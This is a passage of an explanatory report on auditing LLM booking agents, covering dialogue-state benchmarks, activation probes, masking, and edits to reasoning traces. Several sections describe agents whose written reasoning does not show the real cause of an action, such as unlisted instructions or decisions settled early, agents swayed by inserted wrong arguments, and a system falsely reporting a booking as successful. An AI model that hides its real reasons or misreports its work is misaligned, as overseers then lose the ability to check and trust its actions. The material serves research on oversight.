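A figure such as 77.3% is the share of turns on which every slot is correct, so it doesn't imply that 23% of bookings would be wrong. A turn fails if the tracker gets the parking preference wrong, even when the booking depends only on the hotel, the date and the number of nights. A turn on which the agent says goodbye also counts as much as one on which it pays out money. A more relevant measure for a deployer is the share of tool calls for which every slot used was correct at the time of the call. None of these papers reports it, but a company can compute it from a labelled sample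 of its own logs.

### When two people speak

MultiWOZ has only one customer per conversation, but two people may share a chat, such as a couple planning a trip. Song and colleagues added a second user to the 1,000 test conversations in version 2.1. At each turn, GPT-4o chose a type of remark, such as a statement or a request, and wrote a line for the second user. It then checked that the line did not change what the first user wanted, and discarded it after repeated failures, so the correct dialogue state stayed the same.

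All five models they tested became less accurate:

| Model | One speaker | Change with a second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | −3.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 57.8% | −3.5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | −1.4 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.3% | −2.3 points |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 28.0% | −1.1 points |

These are averages of separate scores for five services, which is more lenient than requiring all services to be right at once. That may partly explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears to do much better here than its successor did in Zhu and colleagues' test.

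Three reviewers from the research group read 100 of the altered conversations and found that the slot values remained consistent in 94.5% of cases. GPT-4o lost about as much accuracy on 100 conversations that had no inconsistencies, so the drop doesn't seem to come from badly written lines. A breakdown by type of value is less convincing, because it shows GPT-4o's accuracy on copied values falling by 40.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with a 3.5-point fall in the joint score.

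Unlike real companions, the ones in this study never disagreed with the first user or changed the plan. If one traveller writes "Saturday" and the other replies "Friday is cheaper", a state with a single check-in slot can hold only one of these dates and doesn't record who asked for it. A company that serves groups could store the speaker with each value and require the person who pays to confirm.

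### Wishes that do not fit the slots

A tracker with a perfect score can still lose part of what the customer wanted, because the reference labels use the same slots as the tracker. One of the invented companions asks for a hotel with free parking "for both of us". MultiWOZ's parking slot is essentially a yes-or-no field, so the correct label is "yes", which omits the need for two spaces. A tracker that records "yes" is scored as correct, even though the hotel may have only one space for them.

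A dialogue state can also lose the conditions a user sets. One MultiWOZ user wants a Jamaican restaurant, or a Chinese one if there is no Jamaican one. Eric and colleagues recorded this as two values with Jamaican marked as preferred, which is a reasonable compromise, but most slots don't allow it. Another user needs a train leaving after 10:00. In version 2.4, the departure slot contains "10:00", the same value it would contain if the user wanted the 10:00 train.

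Slots can also be recorded wrongly when the user has no preference. A blank slot means the user hasn't said anything about it, so the agent may need to ask, while "no preference" means the user has answered and the agent should not ask again. When Eric and colleagues corrected the original labels, the most common single change was from blank to "no preference" (6,279 cases). Models still confuse the two. In Song and colleagues' test with one speaker, GPT-4o got 74.6% of "no preference" values right and Gemini 2.0 Flash got 4.7%. The wording can be unclear even to people. For example, "The hotel does not need to have internet though" could mean that the user doesn't want internet or doesn't care.

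Ye and colleagues conclude that some loss is inevitable when software turns free language into a structured state. The deployer can limit the damage by keeping the customer's original message next to each value, so that an investigator who finds "parking: yes" can see what the customer asked for. The saved message doesn't help the agent if its action rule reads only the slot.

### Reading the state back

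The customer is best placed to spot a wrong state. Before booking, the agent can write, "That's the Mill Hotel in Leeds, Saturday 21 March, one night. Shall I book it?" Code should fill in this sentence from the same slots the booking will use, so the customer approves the values the agent will act on.

Customers' corrections can considerably reduce errors in the recorded state. Suppose the hotel, the date and the number of nights are each right 97% of the time, with independent errors. About 9% of bookings would then contain a mistake. If customers notice four out of five of these, and the tracker records their corrections properly, the share of bookings with a mistake falls to less than 2%. The four out of five is an assumption, and customers in a hurry will notice fewer.

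A read-back exposes invented and overwritten values because the customer sees them. It exposes a missed value only if the agent mentions the blank too, for example by adding "no special requests". That phrase also gives the customer a chance to mention something the company has no slot for, such as the second parking space.

Until the customer answers, the state is only the software's interpretation. Her answer adds evidence from outside the software, provided the log links it to the values she was shown. If she later says she wanted Sunday, the company can show that she accepted Saturday.

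Corrections are useful too. If the customer replies, "No, two nights", the log contains the wrong state, the correction and the new state. Across thousands of conversations, the company can count which slots customers correct most often and use those cases to test the next version of the tracker. The count will be too low because some customers say yes to a wrong date, so the company still needs to check a sample of confirmed bookings by hand.

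## Conversational state that stays inside the model

An agent can read a dialogue state back to a customer only if the software writes one, and it doesn't when the model acts directly from the conversation. According to *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), the context then effectively serves as the agent's state. This discards nothing, but at every step the model has to work out again which parts of the growing history still apply.

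If an agent of this kind books Friday, the company has no saved state to inspect, because whatever date the model treated as current existed only in its internal calculations. Dokme and Heck looked for this information in eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using the MultiWOZ and SGD conversations. They studied database searches, each of which the model wrote as a single line such as "domain: hotel; area: centre; stars: 4".

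### Reading the state just before the action

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at every layer. Researchers call these numbers activations. A linear readout, or probe, is a simple formula for recovering a fact from them:

```
score = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + ... + w_d h_d + b
```

Here h_1 to h_d are the activations at one point in the text. To build a readout for parking, researchers take thousands of conversations labeled by whether the user has asked for parking. They leave the language model unchanged and adjust the weights w and the constant b until high scores go with "yes" labels. They then test the formula on conversations not used in the fitting.

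Dokme and Heck applied readouts to the model's activations at the last point before it began its search query. On MultiWOZ, the readouts identified the service the user was asking about with an F1 of 0.926 to 0.976, and the slots the user had specified with an F1 of 0.752 to 0.808. The activations at that point therefore contain a fairly good outline of the dialogue state, for example that the user wants a hotel and has mentioned area and parking.

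Exact values were much harder to find at the point of action. In 3,255 test cases, a user had stated a value exactly three turns before the search. A readout at the words where the user stated it identified the value 96.1% to 99.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% to 31.3% at the point of action. The high scores are partly expected, because the model computes those activations from the word itself and no later message can alter them. A model could also carry the values forward to the point where it acts, but these readouts showed little sign that it had.

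The model seems to retrieve a value only when it needs one. When Dokme and Heck added the slot's name to the query, as if the model had just written "area:", the readouts identified the value in 61.8% to 94.2% of cases. In Qwen-7B, names, times and booking numbers remained hard to read even then. An engineer therefore can't count on finding a full set of slot values inside the model. A readout taken just before the Mill Hotel booking might show that the customer had specified a date, but probably not which date.

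A successful readout also does not show that the model used the information detected. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a readout may detect something that only correlates with the fact it is meant to find, and that later layers may never use that fact. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives an example from a readout that separates true statements from false ones. Removing internal features that mattered to both the readout and the model changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, while removing an equal number that mattered only to the readout changed 6%. To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to alter its internal state and see whether its output changes.

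### Friday after the customer has said Saturday

Dokme and Heck masked parts of the conversation. In a Transformer, attention determines how much each point in a text draws on each earlier one, and masking sets the attention to chosen words to zero. The words stay in the transcript, but nothing after them can draw on them directly. When the researchers masked the place where a user had stated a value, the models' accuracy on that value fell from 47–61% to 20–24%. Masking equally long passages elsewhere changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

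The user's original words therefore matter to the action, which becomes a problem when the user changes her mind. In 304 SGD cases where a user had replaced one value with another, readouts at the two mentions recovered the old value about 87% to 90% of the time and the new one about 89% to 94%, compared with 50% for guessing. A readout at the point of action was little better than guessing at identifying which value was current.

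To measure the old value's influence, Dokme and Heck wrote 214 pairs of short dialogues. In each, the user states a value and later suggests another. The last message either confirms the change or withdraws it, so the first value has the same wording and position in both versions but is current in only one. They measured the model's support for it as

```
support = log P(first value) - log P(second value)
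```

Masking the first value lowered this support by an average of 14.66 when the value was still current and by 6.31 when the user had replaced it. On this logarithmic scale, a fall of 6.31 divides the odds in favour of the old value by about 550. Correction reduced the old value's influence, but a considerable amount remained in all eight models.

In simulated conversations, the models searched with the old value after only a minority of changes: 29 of 753 for Qwen-7B and 121 of 884 for Llama-8B. Masking the old mention corrected 17 of 28 such errors in Qwen and 47 of 121 in Llama, while masking unrelated or random words corrected 7% to 11%. Masking the old mention also rarely harmed searches that were already right. The old mention therefore caused some of these errors, but others need a different explanation.

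For the Mill Hotel, this suggests that "Friday" in the customer's first message and "Saturday" in her second could both have influenced the date in the booking request. The conversation also contained a third date, 20 March, which the agent had searched for before the customer changed her mind. A company running an open model could replay the booking, masking each of these dates in turn. If the agent booked Saturday only when the earlier search was masked, the company would have good evidence that the agent had reused its search values, which the event log alone couldn't establish.

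In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models successive updates to a preference and asked for the latest value. When the models answered with an old value, a readout at that point still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. This seems compatible with Dokme and Heck's weak readouts, because Guo and colleagues' question named the preference, and values also became readable in Dokme and Heck's test once the query contained the slot's name.

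In Qwen, attention went disproportionately to the old values when the answer was wrong. Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified one-layer model that copies a value with a probability equal to the attention on it. If the current value has an attention score of s_c and the old ones have scores from s_1 to s_k, then, leaving out a scaling constant,

```
P(current) / P(any old value) = e^{s_c} / (e^{s_1} + ... + e^{s_k})
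```

Each additional old value makes the denominator larger, even if the current value's score stays the same. If all the scores were equal, two mentions of Friday would together get twice the weight of one mention of Saturday. Real models have many layers and recognise corrections much better than this, but the formula shows why repeating an outdated value could do harm.

The position of a repeated old value also matters. Guo and colleagues moved a mention of an old preference closer to the question, although the text explicitly described that preference as out of date. Qwen2.5-7B then gave an old value in 36.7% of cases, up from 14.8%, while GPT-4o never did. With a small model, an agent that confirms a change as "from Friday to Saturday" may raise the risk of booking Friday, so stating only the new date seems safer.

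### Newer models

Dokme and Heck's models are small or mid-sized by current standards, and the larger ones did better. In a separate test using pairs of dialogues with opposite endings, Llama-70B chose the right value in both versions 72.1% of the time, and Qwen-7B did so 2.7% of the time. Written reasoning may also help. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a small agent that moved files tended to follow outdated information when it acted without reasoning first.

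Some recent models still have trouble when users propose changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, gave eight models tasks spread over several messages, in which the user sometimes proposed a change and then accepted or rejected it. Average accuracy was 55.4% without a proposal, 49.9% after an accepted change and 47.4% after a rejected one. Across ten models, 31% of the new errors after an accepted change contained the replaced value, and 60% of those after a rejected change contained the rejected value.

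The results for tool calls were more mixed. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 41.3% to 34.6% when the user accepted a change, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 51.0% without a change and 51.9% with one. There were only 104 tool-call tasks, so these are differences of seven tasks and one task. Outsiders cannot access the internals of these two models, and nobody has published masking experiments on them, so it is unknown whether their errors arise in the same way.

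### Wishes that never reach the query

An agent may also leave out something the customer asked for. Suppose she wants free parking and the agent's search query has no parking field. The event log shows the omission, but not whether the model had lost track of parking or just failed to include it in the query.

Dokme and Heck sorted such omissions using two measurements. One was the readout for the missing slot just before the query, which they counted as active at a probability of at least 0.70 and inactive at 0.30 or below. For the other, they supplied the slot's name and checked whether the model considered the current value more likely than its strongest competitor. They then tried to repair each omission by adding the slot's name to the model's own draft and letting the model fill in the value. The results for Qwen-7B were:

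| Type of omission | Readout for the slot | Value favoured once the slot is named | Omissions | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inactive | Any | 230 | 47.8% |
| Binding | Active | A competing value | 38 | 13.2% |
| Deployment | Active | The current value | 197 | 93.4% |
| Ambiguous | Unclear, or active without a usable preference | Unclear in some cases | 222 | 55.4% |

In the deployment cases, the model could nearly always supply the right value but had left the slot out of its query. The high repair rate partly follows from the definition, because both the sorting and the repair involve giving the model the slot's name. Dokme and Heck therefore treat the types as predictions of what will help, not as separate mechanisms inside the model. The 47.8% rate for structure shows that the model could often find the value when prompted to look for it, even if the readout had given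 no sign of the slot.

The proportions vary widely between models. Deployment accounted for 11% of omissions in Mistral-7B and 55% in OLMo-7B, so a company would have to repeat the analysis for its own model and for any replacement.

### Correcting the query from a readout

The deployment errors suggest a repair that doesn't require a full dialogue state. Dokme and Heck built a controller that takes the model's draft query and edits it before the search runs:

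1. A readout estimates the probability that each slot is active. The controller proposes adding a missing slot if its probability is above 0.70, and deleting one from the draft if its probability is below 0.50.
2. It cancels a deletion if the user's latest statement about that slot supports keeping it.
3. It takes the value for an added slot from the user's most recent explicit statement. It replaces a value in the draft only if a later message gives a different one in wording that signals a change.
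4. It checks that the edited query is valid, and otherwise sends the model's original.

They tested it on five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, each with 1,000 simulated customer goals. The comparison included two systems that write a complete dialogue state, which code then turns into a query. One used the same language model to write the state, and the other used a small T5 model trained for the purpose.

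| Method | Exactly correct queries | Task success | Correct drafts kept | Wrong drafts repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 31.8% | 27.2% | n/a | n/a |
| Model writes the state, no examples | 35.3% | 32.8% | 50.3% | 20.9% |
| Model writes the state, ten examples | 39.3% | 36.3% | 52.3% | 25.1% |
| Trained T5 tracker | 54.9% | 37.2% | 65.4% | 40.2% |
| Controller | 62.1% | 37.1% | 96.5% | 40.1% |
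| Query built from the correct state | 98.3% | 42.3% | n/a | n/a |

The controller nearly doubled the share of correct queries and almost never made a correct one wrong. It added 5 to 7 milliseconds to a decision that typically took between 0.7 and 1.2 seconds. Its effect on task success was smaller, and the trained tracker did equally well on that measure. Even queries built from the correct state led to success in only 42.3% of conversations, so something other than the query must have caused many of the failures.

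Some of the improvement doesn't depend on looking inside the model. When Dokme and Heck removed every slot whose value the database didn't allow from the original queries, the share of correct queries rose from 31.8% to 44.5%. Any deployer can make this check with ordinary code. The readout seems to help further, because in a separate test on two models the controller did clearly worse when it received readout scores from other conversations.

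The controller would also be a poor defence against the Mill Hotel error. It restored 83.3% of deployment omissions but only 13.1% of binding omissions, where the model favours the wrong value. The search queries had no date field in any case. The controller takes values only from the user's messages, but customers often accept the agent's suggestions. In human-written conversations, it missed 1,576 names of hotels and other places, 64% of which appeared only in the system's messages.

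Most of the tests used simulated users who spoke in fixed templates. Rewriting their messages in more natural language had little effect on the controller. On human-written MultiWOZ conversations, the controller raised the share of correct queries from 16.8% to 32.6%, a large improvement that still left about two-thirds of the queries wrong.

### Adding a state log to such an agent

The obvious way to get a state log from an agent that doesn't keep one is to have the model write the state before it acts, but in Dokme and Heck's tests this changed what the agent did. Of the queries the model got right by acting directly, only about half stayed right. Some wrong ones became right, and task success rose, so the change may well be worth making. But the company would be running a different agent with different errors, and would have to test it again.

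If code builds the query from the written state, as it did in these tests, the state faithfully records why the new agent searched as it did. It cannot be used to explain searches made before the company introduced the written state. If the model wrote a state only to keep on file, the agent's behaviour would not change, but the state would be no more connected to the agent's actions than a tracker running alongside it.

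*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes three intermediate arrangements, in which the software displays the state to the agent, uses it to give the agent an instruction at each turn, or blocks actions that conflict with it. Guo and colleagues tested a simple form of display, in which code identified the current value and repeated it just before the question. This raised accuracy in all seven models, from between 5% and 47% to between 65% and 99%. Llama-3.1-8B still got about a third of the answers wrong, even though the prompt had just stated the right one. In those cases, a log of the prompt would show a correct state that the model did not follow.

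Stronger models may be much better at using a state they are given than at reconstructing it from a history. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 constructed warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus 4.8 answered 18. When the prompt contained the current state instead of the history, both answered all 40 correctly. These results support having code maintain the state wherever it can, for example by copying dates from a form or a confirmed read-back. They don't predict how often an agent will get a date wrong in a hotel booking, which is far shorter than these logs.

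### Who can look inside

Readouts and masking require access to the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "black-box access" to mean that outsiders can send queries and see outputs but cannot inspect activations. A deployer that rents its model through an API is normally in this position. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places access to activations at the "grey-box" and "white-box" levels, which it discusses for outside evaluators.

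A deployer that runs an open model has this access but still needs labelled data. For each model, Dokme and Heck fitted the controller's readout on 22,083 points in MultiWOZ conversations where the correct state was known. A travel company would need labels for its own slots, and its readout would work only for the model it was fitted on.

Without access to activations, the company can still edit the saved conversation and rerun it. It could replace "Friday" in the opening message with "one night next week", change nothing else, and see which date the agent books. This is cruder than masking because it changes what the customer appears to have said, but it needs only the saved text and access to the same version of the model.

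## Whether the action follows the record

Besides editing a saved conversation, a company can leave the conversation alone and edit the dialogue state or the reasoning trace. If the travel agent's trace contains the sentence "The customer wants Friday", the company can change it to "Saturday", let the agent continue from there and see which night it books:

```
effect = P(books Friday | conversation, original record)
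       - P(books Friday | conversation, altered record)
```

A model may act differently on the same input, so each probability is the share of repeated runs in which the agent books Friday. An effect near 1 means the booking depended on the edited words, while an effect near 0 means the agent would have booked Friday without them. The company needs such experiments when a language model reads the record or writes it before acting, but not when code acts on the state.

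### What each alteration can show

*Computation, Not Memory*, by Mouseli and Moayedi, traces several of these tests to Lanham and colleagues (2023), who cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced the text with filler to see whether the answer depended on the reasoning. More recent work, including a 2026 paper by Macar and colleagues, measures the influence of single steps by resampling, which means having the model write a step again and comparing the outcomes.

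| Alteration | If the action changes | If the action stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the record | The agent needed the words, or the computation that went with writing them | The agent could get what it needed elsewhere |
| Replace it with filler | The words mattered | The words may not have mattered |
| Cut it short | Something after the cut mattered | The agent had probably settled on the action by then |
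| Insert a mistake | The agent relied on the statement | The agent ignored the mistake, or noticed it and corrected it |
| Swap in a record from another case | The agent follows the record over the conversation | The agent follows the conversation, or something the two cases share |
| Resample one step | That step influenced the action | Other steps made the same point |

A test in which nothing changes is harder to interpret. If the trace for the Mill Hotel booking mentioned Friday, deleting that word from the trace might leave the booking unchanged, because the agent could still copy the date from its earlier search. That wouldn't prove the agent had ignored the trace when it made the original booking.

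In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) had an agent based on GPT-4o answer questions, then reversed the first step of its reasoning and let it rewrite the remaining steps. Another model compared the new answers with the originals. The answer stayed essentially the same for 96% of scientific questions, 92% of general-knowledge questions and 20% of mathematical ones. In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause global warming, and it still reached its original answer.

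Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning is theatre, but also observes that the agent often spotted the contradiction in a later step and went back to the answer it would have given anyway. In those cases the new trace includes the correction, so the answer may follow from the trace as a whole. The test can't distinguish an agent that ignores its reasoning from one that corrects it. The sample is also weak. The paper describes 500 questions but an audit of only 30 traces, and rates of 92% and 96% are hard to get from 30 traces in three subjects. Still, the gap between mathematics and factual questions is plausible, because a model can recall a fact without working anything out.

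Even a clear effect shows only that the words influenced the action, which may have had other causes that the record omits. And if a tester inserts a sentence the model would never have written, the model's response may be weak evidence of how it uses its own sentences. Resampling avoids this problem because the model writes the replacement. But the replacement will often make the same point as the original, so the tester may need many attempts to get a different one.

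### An agent that moves files

Mouseli and Moayedi applied several of these tests to an agent in a file system with three log files and a report. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. At the start it sees which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips one file's lock and announces which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. The full history stays in the prompt, so if a file began unlocked and the job has flipped its lock once, the agent can work out that it is locked.

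This is a toy task, not a dialogue. Like a customer's change of date, it leaves the old value in the transcript after that value has stopped being true. However, a customer usually states the new value.

The agent ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-9B, two small open models that can act with or without written reasoning. A violation is a command to move or delete a locked file. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file were violations, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each command. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate was 15.2% without reasoning and 3% to 5% with it.

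To find out what made the reasoning useful, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved points for each model and put five different texts before the next command. The violation rates per attempt were:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% (21 of 43) | 40% (21 of 52) |
| As many dots as the reasoning had tokens | 47% (27 of 58) | 40% (21 of 53) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82% (23 of 28) | 40% (10 of 25) |
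| Correct table of every file's lock and location | 32% (32 of 101) | 16% (20 of 128) |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% (3 of 52) | 4% (2 of 46) |

The dots gave no clear benefit, so the improvement came from the words and not just the extra tokens. The words also had to be about the right history, because reasoning from another episode didn't help.

The result for the table is more surprising, because the model often tried to move a file that the table had just listed as locked. The percentages also make the table look somewhat more effective than it was. The models attempted far more moves when shown the table, so the number of violations across the 400 points rose from 21 to 32 for Qwen3-8B and barely changed for Qwen3.5-9B.

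The software only showed the table to the model, so this result is not evidence against using an explicit state to control an agent. Code that refused commands on locked files would have blocked every violation. The file system in this task does refuse them, so each violation was a failed command and no locked file moved. The experiment also does not show how well a reasoning agent would use the table, because none of the five texts combined reasoning with the table.

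When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, most of its errors didn't come from losing track of the locks. In complete episodes, it committed 112 violations on log files, 106 of them on files whose last written value was "locked" and whose lock nobody had flipped since. When Mouseli and Moayedi asked the model about locks of this kind at saved points, its answers were almost perfect. Replacing activations in different parts of the prompt showed that the answer and the action depended on different positions. A travel company that asks its agent which night the customer wants may get the right answer without learning which night the agent used for the booking.

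### Reasoning written for a different history

The swap test used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one file started out locked. Across 114 pairs, Qwen3-8B, using its own reasoning, tried to move the file 45 times when it was unlocked and never when it was locked. Mouseli and Moayedi then gave the model the locked-file history with the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, and it tried to move the locked file in 43 pairs.

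Even with the matching history, the reasoning for the unlocked version led to a move in only 45 of the 114 pairs, so the 43 attempts to move the locked file include nearly every move that could have carried over. Qwen3.5-9B tried to move the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs and, with the same reasoning, moved the unlocked file in 41. When the reasoning stayed fixed, changing the history altered the decision in at most two pairs, so both models followed the reasoning where it disagreed with the history.

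When Mouseli and Moayedi made a smaller edit, changing only the statements about the lock, the decision changed in just one pair. They infer that the action follows the trace's conclusions and plan. If a trace contains "The customer wants Friday" and ends with "so I will book 20 March", changing the first sentence may leave the booking unchanged, even though it is the sentence most like a slot.

The first sentence may still have mattered, because it could have led the model to write the plan before the edit was made. To test that earlier influence, the company has to change the sentence and let the model rewrite everything after it, which brings back the problem of self-correction in *Project Ariadne*. Running both versions of the test would help, provided that someone reads the rewritten text.

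The swap worked better in some cases than in others. In a further set of pairs, the background job had flipped the file's lock once, so the model had to work out the current value. Qwen3-8B again followed the swapped reasoning and tried to move the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it had its own reasoning. The swap made little difference with Qwen3.5-9B. Even when moving the file was allowed, that model's own reasoning led it to do so in only 12 of 303 pairs, so there were few moves for the swap to carry over to the locked file.

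### Notes that were true when the agent wrote them

A trace can influence actions long after the agent wrote it, if the software keeps it in the prompt. For each model, Mouseli and Moayedi chose 75 points at which an earlier reply had correctly described a file as unlocked, then had a background job lock that file. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move the locked file in 31 of the 75 cases when its earlier traces were still in the prompt, and in 10 when the software had removed them. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 17 cases with its traces still in the prompt.

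These notes did harm because they influenced the action, but they were useful while they remained true. When they correctly described a file as locked, attempts to move it fell from 19 to 3 for Qwen3-8B and from 10 to none for Qwen3.5-9B.

Fresh reasoning made both models respond more to the change, but not reliably. Qwen3-8B still tried to move the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the job had flipped the same lock before, and the model seems to have confused the announcements. In a repeated run, labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence cut the errors from 26 to 13. A travel agent could likewise number the customer's changes of date.

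For an agent that reasons before every action, losing its old reasoning may not matter much. In episodes of eight turns, keeping it lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by only half a percentage point, while reasoning afresh lowered the rate by 20.9 points. In episodes of sixteen turns, keeping the old reasoning more clearly reduced the violation rate, from 4.6% to 1.7%. A company whose agent handles long conversations therefore has more reason to check what its chat template removes.

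### Choices that settle before the text announces them

Another toy task gives some idea of when in the trace the model decides. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a text maze in which it had to collect a key and pass through a locked door. At each step the model saw the whole maze, reasoned and moved in one of four directions. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately.

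The model's preference usually settled about halfway through the trace. It gave the move it eventually made an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. In 753 decisions, the model committed to a move in words at some point in the trace. Its preference had nearly always settled before then, typically 523 tokens earlier. The sentence stating a decision may therefore be a poor guide to when or why the model made it.

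The text still had some influence. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave the move that belonged to the reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the prompt's move. They also added a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if the probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so simply adding a sentence doesn't explain the effect.

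A model can follow a written conclusion even if it would have reached the same conclusion without writing it. Injecting a sentence into the trace shows whether a written conclusion is enough to change the action, and cutting the trace short shows whether the action depended on what was cut. A company that runs only one of these tests could misjudge how its agent uses the trace.

The "gap" in the paper's title is a measure of how far the agent's move falls short of what its own information recommends:

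```
gap = expected value of the best move, given the estimated belief
    - expected value of the move made, given the same belief
```

Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's belief about the state of the maze with readouts from its activations, and the values from its past moves. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the estimated belief became vaguer. They conclude that reasoning can bring the action closer to the available information without making that information more precise.

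These figures need some caution because the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while guessing among four directions would give 25%. Some of the gap could therefore be error in the estimates. Asking the model about the maze as its preference changed gives more direct evidence. In 682 changes of preferred move, the correctness of its answers about the current state changed in only 14. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still chose to walk into it, but these are illustrations and don't show how often this happens.

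Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the move by editing activations instead of text. Pushing the activations towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of the same size. Other edits might have worked, so the information at that point in the model may still affect the action.

### Training an agent to resist bad reasons

Training can change how closely an action depends on the trace. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-8B pairs of actions in a text game about household tasks, one from an expert and the other from the model itself. They rewarded the model for picking the expert's action and did not grade its reasoning. They then tested it on 400 new pairs and, in some runs, inserted a plausible but wrong argument as if the model had written it.

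| Result on 400 pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice with the model's own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct choice with no written reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct choice after the wrong argument | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Followed the wrong argument | 81.75% | 28.25% |

Before training, the inserted text almost entirely determined the model's choice. But the model also chose between the two actions no better than chance, so it had little basis for rejecting a bad argument. Training made it better at identifying the right action, and it followed the bad argument much less often.

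Liu and colleagues point out that removing the reasoning lowered the trained model's accuracy, by 23 pairs out of 400, which is evidence that the reasoning affected its choices. But in the great majority of cases the model could choose correctly without writing anything, so it may not have needed the logged argument to make a correct choice.

In the test with the wrong argument, the model could write only its final choice after the inserted text, so when it rejected the argument, it could not explain why. A log of that run would contain a case for one action followed by a different action, a contradiction that software could flag.

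A deployer is right to want an agent that resists bad reasons, especially when web pages or customers can plant them. But the better the agent gets at overriding the text, the less the deployer can assume that the text determined the action. This result comes from one model on simple household tasks, so it doesn't show how much the link between text and action has weakened in commercial agents. It does suggest repeating the intervention tests whenever the supplier retrains the model.

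### Dialogue systems that wrote the state first

Builders of dialogue systems faced a similar problem before reasoning models existed. Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained a small GPT-2 model, SimpleTOD, to write its dialogue state, action and reply in sequence as a single text. After the model wrote the state, software could search a database with it and add the number of matches to the text before the model chose its action.

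SimpleTOD performed worse on MultiWOZ 2.1 when it was given the number of database matches. Its combined score for completing tasks and matching human replies was 90.24 with that number and 92.98 without any search information. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues found that the written state sometimes conflicted with the database, for example over the name of a restaurant, which could have made the counts misleading. The result shows that someone reading the log of such a system shouldn't assume that it offered a restaurant because a search had found one. It doesn't show that the actions ignored the state, because the test removed only the search information and left the state in the text.

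In *AuGPT*, Kulhánek, Hudeček and colleagues (2021) trained another GPT-2 system to recognise when its state and reply didn't match. They corrupted half of the training examples by inserting a random state or reply, or by changing the values in the state but not the topic, and the system had to detect which examples they had altered. The system succeeded in 60.1% of simulated conversations with this training and 57.1% without it.

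The detector was only a training exercise and did not check replies during conversations. A company could run a similar check live, but it would detect only contradictions, not whether the state caused the reply. The two can agree simply because the model derived both from the same conversation.

The record and the action can also agree on something false, which a check for consistency would not catch. In one AuGPT conversation, a user who had booked a train for one person asked for a restaurant table. The system copied the number of people from the train booking to the restaurant booking without asking how many would be eating, then said the booking was successful.

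### A swap test for the travel agent

The travel company could adapt the file-lock pairs to its own agent. It would write two versions of each test conversation, identical except that the customer finally asks for Saturday in one and Sunday in the other. The agent would write its state or reasoning for each version. The company would then swap the records and let the agent book on a copy of the reservation system.

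| Customer's final request | Record written for | Booking if the record decides | Booking if the conversation decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | Sunday | Sunday | Saturday |
| Sunday | Saturday | Saturday | Sunday |

The company should also run each conversation with its own record. If the agent still books the wrong night, it has a different fault. The company can test reasoning this way only if the model lets it insert text into the thought block. Dialogue state is easier to swap when the software places it in the prompt.

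The test measures how the agent usually behaves, and one booking may be an exception. To explain the Mill Hotel booking, the company would have to replay that conversation from the saved input. Suppose the agent books Friday in 40 of 50 runs with the original trace and in 38 of 50 after the company changes every mention of the date in the trace. The effect is 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04, which is too small to distinguish from chance, so the company should look for the cause outside the trace.

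If the record determines what the agent books, the company can explain the bookings more easily, but the agent will book the wrong night whenever the customer gave the right date but the record has the wrong one. Reading the recorded date back to the customer before booking is then especially important.

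## Influences that the reasoning trace leaves out

A swap test can show that the travel agent books whichever night appears in its reasoning trace, but not why that night appears there. Suppose the company's standing instructions include the line about filling unsold Friday rooms, which leads the model to write, "Friday has the best availability, so I will book 20 March." The booking follows the trace, but nobody reading the trace would learn about the instruction.

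To detect an influence that the trace leaves out, a tester has to know about it from another source. Researchers usually ensure this by adding the influence themselves.

### The hint method

The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the tester saves its answer and trace.
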